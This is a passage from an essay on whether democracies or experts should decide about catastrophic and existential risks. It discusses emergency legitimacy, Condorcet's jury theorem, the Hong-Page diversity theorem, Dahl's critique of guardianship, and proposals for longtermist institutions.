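In his account to Buck, Compton was weighing one catastrophe against another. He thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Stopping the project would have avoided any chance of ignition but increased the chance that Germany got the bomb first.

Measures against catastrophe often replace one danger with another, and somebody has to choose which to accept. Stratospheric aerosols, for example, would reduce warming but create the risk of termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if the injections stopped. Cremer and Kemp quote Ord's remark that if we steer humanity to a place of safety, we will have time to think, and they ask who "we" is. They want scholars to ask separately who may recommend measures and who may choose between them, two roles that the same small group held at Los Alamos.

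Separating the two jobs would help, but less than it first appears. Whoever draws up the options can leave one out, and whoever estimates the risks has to decide how cautious to be. The 1946 report deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever there was doubt. That was sensible, but it involved a judgment about which kind of mistake would be worse.

The reasons for accepting a risk can also change. Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, according to Inside Science, and it surrendered two months before the Trinity test. By then, the danger Compton had described could no longer justify the test. If the public had approved the project in 1942 to stop Hitler, it might reasonably have expected to be asked again.

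### Safety before democracy

All this assumes that the public will survive to be consulted, which is why some philosophers put safety before democracy. In a passage that Mittiga quotes, Bernard Williams said that the first question of politics is how to secure "order, protection, safety, trust, and the conditions of cooperation". He called it first because people can't solve other political problems until they have solved this one. But he thought safety usually wasn't enough to make a government legitimate. The government also had to use its power in ways that were acceptable, by standards that vary between societies and periods, and it couldn't itself become the terror it was supposed to end.

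In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas argued that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, which seems to rule out even Compton's three-in-a-million risk. He also saw a practical advantage in autocracy, because an autocrat can impose large sacrifices to protect the future without first winning consent, whereas an elected leader who tried might soon lose office. But he recognised that the autocrat would have to be well informed and well intentioned.

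Mittiga combines the concern for safety with the concern for acceptable government by distinguishing two levels of legitimacy:

- *Foundational legitimacy* requires that a government can and does protect its citizens, and that it has the power to go on doing so.
- *Contingent legitimacy* requires that a government uses its power in ways that are acceptable to the people under it. Today that usually means democracy and individual rights, but in other periods it depended on a ruler's ancestry or religion.

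In normal times a government can meet both requirements. In an emergency they may conflict, and Mittiga argues that safety then takes priority, because people must be alive to live well. He points out that liberal democracies already behave this way. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the protection against unlawful detention, during the American Civil War, and many governments postponed elections and restricted movement during the COVID-19 pandemic.

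Mittiga then applies the argument to climate change. If ordinary democratic politics blocked efforts to prevent disaster, a government might legitimately restrict meat, censor climate denial, bar people with ties to polluting industries from office or overturn referendums that had rejected carbon taxes. He presents this as a warning that people who dislike such measures should act early enough to make them unnecessary. He also argues that emergency measures must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success and go no further than the crisis requires.

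The argument looks even stronger when applied to extinction, because a country may resume elections after suspending them for five years, but extinction would end them permanently. Since foundational legitimacy includes the ability to protect people in future, a government that left its citizens defenceless against a foreseeable plague would lack that legitimacy even before anyone fell ill.

The arguments for giving the public a say don't clearly count against emergency rule. If it's wrong to impose a grave risk on people without their permission, a majority that votes to ignore a plague wrongs the minority, as well as people abroad who had no vote. An official who overruled that majority could claim to be protecting both groups.

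### Crisis, emergency and evidence

The blog post *Democracy and Climate Action* reconstructs Mittiga's reasoning as two premises. A policy that is incompatible with a society's survival is not legitimate, and in some emergencies every non-authoritarian policy is incompatible with survival. These premises imply that non-authoritarian policies are illegitimate in those emergencies, but not that authoritarian ones are legitimate, because perhaps no policy is. To reach that further conclusion, the post suggests adding the assumption that some policy is always legitimate.

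That assumption is questionable. If a society could survive only by enslaving half its members, many people would say that it had no legitimate option. Mittiga himself says that no environmental policy, however badly needed, could legitimate a regime that practised chattel slavery, so he probably can't accept the assumption without restrictions. The post also discusses an objection by the political scientist Alexander Wuttke, who doubted the factual premise that democracy would stand in the way. If that premise is false, Mittiga's argument may still be valid, but it doesn't apply to any real government.

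Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, take the factual objection much further. They distinguish a crisis, which anyone can proclaim, from a legal emergency, which only the proper authorities can declare and only when ordinary lawmaking can't cope. Climate change is urgent and dangerous, they say, but it isn't sudden or temporary, and "there is time to make laws". On their reading, people who want emergency rule believe that democracies are unwilling to act, but would need to show that they are unable to. They add that even lawful emergency powers leave governments answerable to legislatures, courts and voters, although officials act first and face review later.

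In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) replies that his critics have misread him as an advocate of authoritarianism, and repeats that emergency powers must pass his three tests. He also rejects the idea that emergencies must be sudden and brief. He thinks it would be an emergency if astronomers found an asteroid likely to hit the Earth by the end of the century, and only decades of work starting now could prevent catastrophe. He is surely right that the long warning wouldn't make the danger less grave. But the example doesn't show that anyone would need to suspend democracy, because a parliament could fund the work over those decades.

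The dispute over evidence is more damaging to the safety-first case. Lazar and Wallace point out that studies Mittiga cited in 2021 found that democracies, especially those with little corruption, do more about climate change than autocracies. Mittiga answers that the research is scant and shows no clear advantage for either. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), another contribution to the exchange, also doubts that regime type is the main obstacle, because fossil-fuel interests can capture policy in democracies and autocracies alike. Good Authority's *Can Democracy Solve the Climate Crisis* reports an argument more favourable to autocracy, Thea Riofrancos's view that the long-term state planning behind China's energy transition may be hard to combine with regular elections.

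If the evidence favours neither side, as Mittiga says, it can't support giving up democracy, since anyone proposing to do so would have to show that the alternative works better. In 2025 he suggested giving legal authority to citizens' assemblies, which would be a large change, but towards more popular control. ZNetwork's *Eco Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy* reaches a similar view using his two levels, and blames the West's climate failures on too little democracy. In *A Reply to Our Critics*, Lazar and Wallace (2025) also deny defending existing institutions as they stand. By the end of the exchange, both sides wanted democracies to change and neither recommended dictatorship.

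### What would justify suspending democracy

These points suggest that the principle of putting safety first could justify suspending democracy only if suspension were necessary and likely to work, and if democracy could be reliably restored afterwards. They do not refute the principle itself.

Necessity is easiest to show when there are only hours to act, and hardest when there is plenty of time but the public refuses. If a lethal pathogen escaped from a laboratory tonight, nobody would expect officials to hold a referendum before closing the roads. Mittiga raises the harder case, asking what should happen if a majority votes not to deal with a threat to everyone's existence. It would matter little to the people who died as a result whether the public had been unable or unwilling to act. But if refusal alone counted as necessity, any group convinced of a danger could set aside any vote it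 lost. At the least, the group would have to show outsiders that the danger was real and that persuasion could not work in time.

Suspension would also have to be effective, and for global dangers, one country's obedience may achieve little. The three largest emitters, China, the United States and India, produce 42.6% of global emissions, according to Mittiga. Even if all three became dictatorships and cut their emissions to zero, more than half of global emissions would remain. Lazar and Wallace conclude that no single state could call authoritarian climate rule necessary unless at least the key states adopted it too. The case would be stronger for a danger that one government could remove by itself, such as a single laboratory on its territory. Removing such a danger would probably also require much less power.

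Another question is how emergency powers end. Mittiga notes that in the Roman Republic, the Senate regularly reviewed a dictator's powers and decided whether to renew them. Lazar and Wallace compare routine emergency rule to leaving a loaded gun on the table, and cite the Weimar Republic, where repeated rule by decree made Hitler's rise easier. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) raise a more general concern, that institutions tend to persist and to shape the ones that follow. They also mention Bryan Caplan's fear that future surveillance technology could help a dictator stay in power for a very long time.

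A return to democratic rule is especially hard to guarantee for the dangers for which the safety-first argument seems strongest. Emergency powers are supposed to end when the emergency does, as floods and wars do. But once people know how to engineer a deadly virus, somebody could do it in any later year. Ord's existential security requires risk to stay low indefinitely, so if the danger justified emergency rule for as long as it lasted, that rule would never end.

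Someone also has to decide when the danger begins and when it has passed. Mittiga favours a transparent standard fixed in advance, whereas Lazar and Wallace rely on the proper authorities. Mittiga objects that more than 2,300 jurisdictions have already declared a climate emergency, so the authorities don't agree. If the people who declare an emergency also gain power from it and decide when it ends, they are in much the same position as the physicists who checked their own bomb before Trinity. But whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere had a definite answer that other physicists could later confirm, while whether a society is safe enough to resume elections depends partly on how much danger its members are willing to accept.

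## Whether the many judge catastrophic risk better than the few

Cremer and Kemp think most people would probably use a say over shared dangers well, and they expect democracies to make fewer mistakes than other systems in the long run. This argument is about knowledge, not fairness, so it would fail if small groups of experts judged better, even if everyone were still owed a say. Its defenders usually rely on a 1785 theorem about juries and a 2004 model of problem-solving.

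### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet considered a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right doesn't change the chance that the others are. Condorcet showed that the majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the group grows.

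If three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%.

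Majority voting in a large group magnifies even a slight tendency among voters to be right or wrong. Suppose 10,000 people vote on a yes-or-no technical question, of whom 100 know the answer and 9,900 guess at random. The guesses mostly cancel out, and the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if the guessers are right 49% of the time instead of 50%, the majority is right only about 16% of the time.

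A larger group can make up for its members' lack of ability, up to a point. Seventeen voters who are each right 60% of the time do as well as one expert who is right 80% of the time, and about 60 of them match five such experts. But a larger group can do worse if each new member is less competent than the last, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains.

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but their judgments still aren't independent if they have all read the same misleading report. Suppose the shared evidence is sound three times out of four, and each voter is right 70% of the time when it is sound but only 30% of the time when it is misleading. Each voter is then right 60% of the time on average. If their judgments were independent, a majority of 101 such voters would be right about 98% of the time, but with shared evidence it is right only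 about 75% of the time. Adding a million voters would barely help, because the majority would still almost always be wrong when the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem that allows for such shared influences, in which large groups are fallible but still do better than small ones.

### Solvers who get stuck in different places

Condorcet's voters choose between options that somebody has already found. In 2004 the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a model of how groups find good options. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example, which can be simplified to four plans and two problem-solvers. Each solver starts from a plan and tries to improve it.

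| Starting plan | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | Moves to B | Stuck |
| B | 50 | Stuck | Moves to C |
| C | 75 | Moves to D | Stuck |
| D | 100 | Stays | Stays |

Solver 1 is better on average, reaching a value of 75 across the four starting plans, while Solver 2 reaches about 69. But starting from A, Solver 1 alone stops at B. If the two take turns, Solver 2 then moves from B to C, and Solver 1 finishes at D. A second copy of Solver 1 would also have stopped at B, so the team gains more from adding a weaker solver who thinks differently than from adding another copy of the stronger one.

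Hong and Page turned this idea into a theorem. They assumed that all solvers rank solutions the same way, that no solver ever makes a solution worse, and that no solver always finds the best one alone. They also assumed that whenever the group hasn't reached the best solution, some type of solver can improve on the current one. Under these and some more technical conditions, a large enough group drawn at random from a large population will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the best individuals.

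They also simulated solvers searching a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had its own three step sizes, such as 3, 7 and 11, and moved ahead by one of them whenever that led to a higher value. When one solver got stuck, the next took over from the same position. On average, random teams of ten reached slightly higher values than teams of the ten best solvers. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

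### Landemore's extension to politics

Landemore, whose definition of democracy Cremer and Kemp adopt, applied these results to government. She argues that nobody knows which problems a country will face over the coming decades, so nobody can pick out in advance the people whose ways of thinking it will need, and the safest policy is to include everyone. When citizens deliberate, they can improve on one another's ideas as Hong and Page's solvers do, and a majority vote then combines their predictions. She concludes that existing democracies should be much more inclusive and suggests replacing elected representatives with randomly selected ones.

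For voting, Landemore also uses Page's diversity prediction theorem. The squared error of a crowd's average prediction equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their predictions. Suppose a pandemic will kill 10 million people, and two forecasters predict 8 million and 12 million. Measured in millions, their average squared error and the variance of their predictions are both 4, so the crowd's squared error is 4 − 4 = 0. Landemore infers that an extra unit of diversity reduces the crowd's error as much as an extra unit of individual ability.

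Romaniega objects that diversity and individual error can't be changed separately in this way. If the second forecaster predicts 20 million instead of 12 million, the variance rises from 4 to 36, but the average squared error rises from 4 to 52. The crowd's squared error therefore rises from 0 to 16, although its members disagree more.

### Thompson's criticism and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called the 2004 paper's arguments "fundamentally flawed". One of her objections was a counterexample with two mediocre solutions that are equally good. One solver always swaps the first for the second, and another always swaps it back. Somebody can always change the solution, as the theorem required, but the solution never improves.

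Page replied that his theorem requires some solver to find a *better* solution, which rules out the counterexample. Romaniega points out that the condition in Page's book doesn't say this. Either way, the theorem is easy to repair, so the objection does little to weaken it.

The charge that the theorem is trivial is more serious. Hong and Page assume that the best individual sometimes fails and that a diverse enough group can always take the next step. It follows almost immediately that the group does better. Romaniega shows that the theorem's "best individuals" are all copies of one solver, and that by assumption a million copies achieve no more than one. The theorem therefore doesn't support Landemore's claim that a random group of people who think differently beats "a bunch of Einsteins", because it compares the random group with copies of a single Einstein. It also doesn't cover Hong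 and Page's own example of a firm that tests 1,000 applicants and can hire either 20 of the top scorers or 20 people at random, because real top scorers would have different ideas.

Romaniega also changes the assumptions and proves an opposite theorem, in which an able group beats a more diverse one. He doesn't claim that his version describes society either, but it shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

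Most of Hong and Page's defenders have concentrated on the simulation, where the ten best solvers really are different from one another. Thompson thought the random teams did well because of their randomness rather than their diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that diversity does explain their success. But he, Patrick Grim and others also found, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), that the result depends on the kind of problem. The positions in Hong and Page's simulation had random values, so a solver who did well on one problem had no advantage on the next. When neighbouring positions had similar values, skill carried over from one problem to another, and teams of the best solvers could beat random ones.

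A team of five virologists studying pandemics may gain more from adding a nurse or a logistics manager than a sixth virologist, because the virologists may all overlook the same thing. This supports Cremer and Kemp's call for a wider range of people to study existential risk. It gives much less support to the view that a whole electorate would judge these risks better than a varied team of specialists.

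### Disasters with no precedent

The knowledge argument is also in tension with the rest of Cremer and Kemp's case. Hong and Page's theorem assumes that solvers all want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it. If people want different futures, as Cremer and Kemp also claim, they have no shared ranking of those futures, so the theorem can't show that deliberation will find the best one. It could at most support democratic judgement on factual questions, such as whether a virus will spread through the air.

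The jury theorem requires one answer to be correct before anyone votes, though voters don't all have to share the same values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this doesn't require moral truths that hold for all societies, since a society's existing standards could determine what counts as correct. But humanity as a whole has no existing standard that settles whether a billion fair years on Earth would be a success or a catastrophe.

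Even on factual questions, the conditions under which the many judge better than the few are harder to meet for catastrophes than for ordinary policy. Most people know about floods or unemployment from many sources, including their own lives. They probably learn about engineered pandemics from a few experts and the journalists who quote them. If those experts are wrong, millions of people may be wrong in the same direction. Rule by a small group has this problem too, because experts who trained in the same departments can share errors.

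People also can't learn much about catastrophic risk from results. Hong and Page's solvers can tell when they have found a better solution, and a town can see whether its new flood wall holds. But if a policy cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0.5%, humanity's chance of surviving the century would rise only from 99% to 99.5%, so survival would be almost no evidence that the policy had worked. Cremer and Kemp themselves say it's unclear how anyone could check the accuracy of Ord's estimates of existential risk. Their claim that democracies make fewer mistakes in the long run faces the same difficulty, because nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction.

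Some questions are too technical for most people to judge. In 1945, very few people could have checked whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Voters who guessed at random would have added nothing to the physicists' calculation, and vivid stories about a burning sky might have pushed them towards the wrong answer.

None of this shows that we should give power to the most competent people, because we would first have to identify them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people may judge better than others, but argues that nobody can establish who they are beyond reasonable doubt, so anyone excluded could fairly object to being ruled by them. This objection is particularly strong for unprecedented disasters, where even experts have no record of successful predictions.

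### The case for experimenting with other systems

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* (2024), take the doubts about voters much further. They work within the theory of John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their position in society or which generation they belonged to. Because they don't know their generation, they must choose principles that they would want earlier generations to have followed. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political liberty, including an equal vote for everyone. Porter and Gibbons reply that nobody would want earlier generations to have followed principles that made extinction more likely, and that equal votes might do so.

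They give three reasons for doubting democracy:

- *Voter ignorance*: A single vote almost never changes the result, so most people have little reason to spend time learning about politics. Politicians then respond to uninformed preferences.
- *Voter irrationality*: For the same reason, a false political belief costs the person who holds it very little, while changing one's mind may cost friends.
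- *Short-termism*: Elected politicians gain from benefits that people can see before the next election. They can leave the costs to later generations, who can't vote them out.

"Political experimentalism" would let societies try systems without equal votes. It is not a defense of dictatorship, since societies would have to keep Rawls's other requirements, such as liberty of conscience and fair equality of opportunity. Candidates include *epistocracy*, which gives more power to people who know more, and *lottocracy*, in which randomly selected citizens govern. Its proponents compare democracy to a racehorse with three legs in casts. Someone who has not seen the other horses can't be sure they are healthier, but still has reason to doubt that this one is the best bet in every race.

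Porter and Gibbons don't claim to know which political system would minimise existential risk, or even to know that democracy wouldn't. They claim only that existential risk gives the parties a significant reason to drop democracy as a requirement of justice. Other considerations might outweigh that reason, especially Rawls's argument that equal political liberty supports citizens' self-respect.

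They then answer the objection that crowds are wise. They argue that most voters probably don't reach Condorcet's 50% threshold on many important issues, including existential risk, and that the correct policy is often not on the ballot. Diverse groups outperform experts only if their members are competent enough, and Porter and Gibbons think the evidence shows that electorates aren't. Some defenders of democracy say that voters can instead follow parties or journalists who know more, but parties often pander to mistaken beliefs, and finding out which sources are reliable takes effort.

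Another objection is that we could reform democracy instead of abandoning it, for instance by protecting future generations in the constitution or giving young people more votes. Porter and Gibbons accept that reforms could make governments look further ahead, but doubt that this would be enough, because a country might "replace ignorant and irrational short-termism with ignorant and irrational long-termism". Giving the young extra votes would also abandon equal political liberty, so the proposal hardly supports requiring that liberty. They are more hopeful about randomly selected assemblies, whose members could hear experts and deliberate, but suspect that these might do better still if they screened out the least informed citizens.

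Porter and Gibbons's conclusion follows fairly easily from their premises, partly because it is so modest. Nobody knows whether any system always minimises existential risk, so the same doubt applies to every alternative. We would also learn less from the experiments than the name suggests, because, as Porter and Gibbons admit, nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to see which governments handle it best. They would have to judge a new system by how well it handled other long-term problems, and success with pensions might not predict success with engineered viruses.

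The argument may also justify too much. Porter and Gibbons say that the parties might have reason to reject any of Rawls's other requirements that hindered the prevention of existential catastrophe. That could include even liberty of conscience, if restricting it were found to reduce the risk.

Much of their disagreement with Landemore over lottocracy, or rule by randomly selected citizens, is about what to call it. They count it as non-democratic because it doesn't give everyone an equal vote, whereas Landemore recommends random selection as a way to make democracy more equal. Epistocracy differs from lottocracy because it would deliberately give some citizens less power than others.

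### Whether democracies neglect the future

There is good evidence that voters undervalue prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared disaster spending in the United States with later election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, so politicians had little electoral reason to prepare. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness was worth about $15 in reduced future damage.

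But a study of one democracy can't show that autocracies do better. An autocrat who fears a coup next year may care even less about the next generation than a politician who has to face voters. Porter and Gibbons do not deny that today's democracies outperform today's autocracies overall, and they cite arguments that democracies are richer, less prone to famine and better at dealing with climate change.

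They are reluctant to conclude much from this record. They say many scholars credit the peace and prosperity of democracies more to liberal institutions than to elections. They also cite Stefan Wurster's 2013 comparison of environmental policy, which found that any democratic advantage was limited to local problems and those with easy technical solutions. Existential risks are usually neither local nor easy to solve.

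Wurster's finding that democracies do no better on hard problems weakens the case for democracy more than it strengthens the case for autocracy, because it doesn't show that democracies do worse. Porter and Gibbons are right that we can learn little from existing autocracies about a liberal system without equal votes, but that leaves their alternative with almost no record. It would depend on courts and newspapers staying free under rulers whom most people couldn't vote out.

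### Dahl's answer to guardianship

Even if experts understood the facts much better than everyone else, they would need a further argument to show that they should decide. *Guardianship* is rule by a few, justified by their superior knowledge or virtue. Plato defended it, and nuclear strategy seems to be a strong modern case for it, since it's technical and secret, and mistakes could kill millions.

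The political scientist Robert Dahl answered this case in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). A good guardian would have to know what the weapons can do, which aims are worth pursuing, and how much risk is worth taking for them. Technical training teaches only the first of these. An engineer can know how a missile works without any special insight into how many foreign civilians a country may threaten to kill to deter an attack. Compton's technical training likewise gave him no special insight into how much risk was acceptable when he set his three-in-a-million limit.

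Dahl also distinguished delegating decisions to experts from giving up control over those decisions. A patient may follow a surgeon's advice almost every time and still be free to refuse an operation. Citizens can let specialists run a reactor or a vaccine programme while keeping the power to change its aims or replace the people in charge.

Ordinary voters aren't moral experts either, as a defender of guardianship could reply, but that doesn't give specialists a better claim to rule. Dahl's argument shows that technical skill alone doesn't entitle people to rule, though it doesn't show that the public will choose well. It also raises a problem for epistocracy. Giving extra votes to people who passed a virology test would also give more weight to their views about privacy and acceptable danger, which the test didn't measure.

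### Experts estimate, citizens choose

Dahl's answer suggests dividing the work, so that experts estimate what each option would do and citizens choose between them. This can work well for something like a dam. Engineers might estimate that the existing wall has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, that a higher one would cut this to 1 in 10,000, and how much the higher one would cost. The people living below the dam can then decide whether the extra safety is worth the money.

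The division is less clear when the estimates depend on values. Suppose one health programme would prevent 1,000 deaths among people with ten years left to live, and another would prevent 400 deaths among children with 70 years left. The first saves more lives, but the second saves more years of life (28,000 against 10,000). An expert who reports only one of these figures has already made part of the choice. Cremer and Kemp warn that numbers can make such judgements look objective. Headline estimates of catastrophe have the same problem. Ord's figure of 1 in 6 is for existential catastrophe within a century, while the astronomer Martin Rees's figure of 1 in 2 also covers the collapse of civilisation. Part of the gap may reflect what each decided to count.

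The division also works badly when experts disagree widely. If one specialist puts the yearly risk from a laboratory at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million, almost any voter would close the laboratory on the first estimate, and many would keep it open on the second. The decision then depends more on which expert citizens believe than on what they value, and they may be poorly placed to judge between experts. They could still decide how cautious to be when experts disagree.

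Experts can also remove an option by calling it unrealistic. Cremer and Kemp complain that scholars of existential risk often assume that nobody can stop a dangerous technology, and so rarely compare a ban with other measures. Their counterexample is weather modification, which the United States used during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention prohibited hostile uses, and they think it has curtailed further research. One case can't show that bans would work for engineered viruses or advanced AI. But whether a ban is feasible depends partly on how much people are willing to give up for it, and experts can't find that out without asking them. Citizens would therefore need to take part before the estimates are finished, and be able to request figures for options the experts left out.

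## Speaking for people who do not yet exist

Most of the people whom a catastrophe could affect are not yet alive, so they cannot join experts and citizens in arguing about which risks to accept. Schmidt and Barrett cite an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that about 10^14 people are still to come if humanity stays on Earth, or more than 10,000 for each person alive today. If all of them had a vote, everyone alive today would together hold fewer than one vote in 10,000.

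Somebody would have to cast future people's votes for them and guess what they want. Suppose a parliament considered a permanent ban on settling space. One representative of future people might oppose it because it would prevent trillions of happy lives, and another might support it because a fair society on Earth is all that anyone needs. Both could be sincere, and nobody could check which of them was right about what future people want. A child's guardian also has to guess, but the child can grow up and complain to the guardian, while the representatives of people born in 2300 will have died long before those people can complain.

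Representing future people is stranger when the risk is extinction, because the people supposedly represented would never exist if it happened. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is never born loses anything. A representative who treats extinction as the worst possible harm to future people has taken a side in that dispute.

### Institutional longtermism

*Institutional longtermism* is the view that we should give significant weight to very long-term effects when judging institutions. Schmidt and Barrett think this is easier to defend than asking individuals to put the distant future first. A single donation has a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe, whereas the United States government spends about $6 trillion a year and can pass laws. Most people also think that parents may favour their own children but that legislators shouldn't favour their friends, so impartial concern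 for future strangers seems less demanding when applied to governments.

Schmidt and Barrett find that longtermism conflicts most starkly with ordinary political values over legitimacy. Common theories of legitimacy require that the governed consent to their government, that its decisions come from a fair democratic procedure, or that it can justify its laws to all reasonable citizens. Most citizens haven't consented to longtermist priorities, voted for them or accepted the reasons behind them. A longtermist government can't defend itself by saying it will produce more legitimacy later, because most theorists treat legitimacy as a limit on what governments may do now, rather than as a good to maximise.

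The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Schmidt and Barrett cite a survey in which most legal professionals and laypeople thought the law should protect future people much more than it does. That is some evidence for legal reform, but people can agree with the idea and still reject every programme that would cost them money. Schmidt and Barrett are more sceptical of extending Mittiga's argument about emergencies to the distant future, because few theorists accept that a government can earn legitimacy by doing enough good.

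A more radical reply is that governments must also justify themselves to future people. Tyler John argues that whatever makes a government answerable to the people it rules, such as coercion or domination, also holds between that government and later generations. Ludvig Beckman objects that present governments can't rule future people, because future people can repeal any law they inherit. This objection would fail if longtermists made their rules impossible to repeal. They would then be ruling future people and would owe them a say, which nobody can give to people who do not yet exist.

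Schmidt and Barrett think that whether democracy counts against longtermism depends on why democracy is valuable. If it's valuable for its results, they think longtermists should probably support it. The only systematic attempt they know of to score how well governments pursue long-term goals found a strong correlation with democracy. This correlation can't show that democracy causes governments to plan ahead, since rich countries are more often democratic and can also better afford to plan.

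If democracy is valuable because people deserve an equal say, it is hard to decide which people should have one. The all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects, seems to include future generations, but our decisions partly determine who will be born. If a government builds a new railway, some people will meet who otherwise wouldn't have, and in a few centuries almost everyone alive may owe their existence to it. It is hard to say that the railway made those people worse off, since they would not have existed without it. This *non-identity problem* makes it unclear whether present decisions affect future people in the way the principle requires.

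### Who would serve, and what they could block

John and MacAskill (2021), in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, propose four ways to make governments look further ahead.

| Proposal | Who would do the work | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Research institutes inside government | Researchers, perhaps chosen by professional associations | Publish reports, which legislators might have to read and answer |
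| Posterity impact statements | Whoever proposes a law with long-term effects | None to block laws, though sponsors might have to insure against the damage they expect |
| Futures assembly | 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, serving for about two years | Give non-binding advice |
| Upper house for future generations | Randomly chosen citizens, perhaps with some randomly chosen experts | Propose laws and block any bill |

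John and MacAskill think governments could adopt the first three straight away. No government has tried a futures assembly, but Ireland set up a 100-member citizens' assembly in 2016, and its deliberations led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. This is close to what Cremer and Kemp want, since a small group deliberated and a much larger one then voted. John and MacAskill go further and say that a futures assembly's recommendations would have nearly the authority of a consensus among the whole population. That seems too strong. A random sample can represent living people but not unborn ones, and after two years of expert evidence its members may no longer agree even with the people they were drawn from.

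John and MacAskill acknowledge that the upper house is much more speculative. Its only constitutional task would be to choose measurable long-term targets with an independent research body and then pursue them. Decades later, members' pensions would depend on how well the house had met those targets, or on how its work was judged by the members then serving, who would know that their own successors would judge them too. In *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, John proposes similar retrospective accountability for citizens' assemblies of young people.

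Rewarding members later gives them a reason to look a few decades ahead, but it doesn't help them work out what future people will want. Someone still has to decide whether the targets include economic growth, wilderness or the settlement of Mars. The scheme is weakest against extinction, because no one would be left to cut the pensions of members who had allowed it. Since both houses would have to pass every law, the upper house could block a bill that weakened laboratory safety but couldn't force the lower house to pay for vaccines.

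### The substitution test

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory and Maheshwari argue that institutional longtermism is incompatible with democracy. They say that even the moderate version, which gives the long term significant weight without making it the only thing that matters, requires institutions with five features:

- *Permanence*: Protecting people from pandemics or dangerous AI takes decades. Politicians won't start programmes that their successors might kill, and experts won't build careers in a body that might disappear, so voters must be nearly unable to abolish it.
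- *Irreversibility*: A council can survive for 50 years while politicians ignore its advice and cut its budget. Its decisions therefore need protection as well, such as a rule that only a 90% majority can change them.
- *Expert authority*: Most voters and politicians aren't trained to estimate extinction risks or compare possible populations, so specialists must have binding power.
- *Insulation from popular pressure*: Living people pay now for benefits they may never see, which gives them reason to resist. Officials need guaranteed funding and long terms, perhaps of 20 years.
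- *Priority for future people*: There could be quadrillions of them, so their interests must prevail when they conflict with those of the 8 billion people alive today.

Gregory and Maheshwari then describe four features of democracy and imagine replacing each of them.

| Feature of democracy | Replacement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic renewal: officials must regularly return to voters for authority | Permanence | A Future Generations Council whose members might serve for life |
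| Reversibility: later majorities can undo earlier decisions | Irreversibility | AI safety rules that only a 90% majority can alter |
| Shared time: officials answer to people who live alongside them | Priority for future people, and insulation from living ones | Boards for "future stakeholders" that can overrule present majorities |
| Openness: each generation can choose its own direction | Expert authority | A panel of AI safety experts with binding power over technology policy |

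Gregory and Maheshwari call this the *substitution test*, and compare it to replacing the parts of a car. A car with a new engine is still a car, but someone who also replaces the wheels, transmission, steering and frame has built something else. A country that made all these substitutions might still hold elections, but its voters could no longer dismiss the officials who mattered or change the most important policies. They allow that such a system might be good, and that humanity's survival might even justify it. They also accept that democracies can plan ahead in ordinary ways. They object that longtermists want both this much power over the future and democratic legitimacy.

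They are surely right that a country with all five features throughout its main institutions would not be a democracy. It's much less clear that the moderate view requires such a country.

### Whether the moderate view needs all five

A commenter on the post replied that a pure longtermist might want these features but doesn't need them. A safety policy that a simple majority can repeal is still worth having while it lasts. Suppose an agency would reduce the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points a year, or about one point over a century. If politicians closed it after ten years, it would still have reduced the chance by 0.1 points. The commenter also compared longtermism to animal welfare, whose supporters might like laws that 90% of voters couldn't repeal but can pursue their cause without them.

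The argument for giving future people priority needs a stronger premise than Schmidt and Barrett's moderate view, which is only that we should "often give significant weight" to long-term effects. Gregory and Maheshwari start from this view but multiply future people's interests by their numbers, as a strong longtermist might, and so conclude that those interests almost always prevail. Schmidt and Barrett's 2022 draft made a stronger claim, that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority" when shaping institutions, but other priorities can still outweigh a key priority.

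Longtermists also have their own reasons to avoid irreversibility. Schmidt and Barrett worry about locking in values that later prove mistaken, and suggest looking for institutions that are good at improving themselves. The reader who commented on the post thinks future people will probably know better than we do how to protect the long term. An unalterable AI safety rule written in 2025 might have forbidden whatever method researchers later found to work best. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that longtermists have underestimated how well ordinary liberal institutions can manage the far future.

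Gregory and Maheshwari are right that someone who has studied population ethics for years knows more about it than a person chosen at random. But a government can use that knowledge by asking specialists for advice, and Dahl's argument against guardianship is a reason not to give them binding power.

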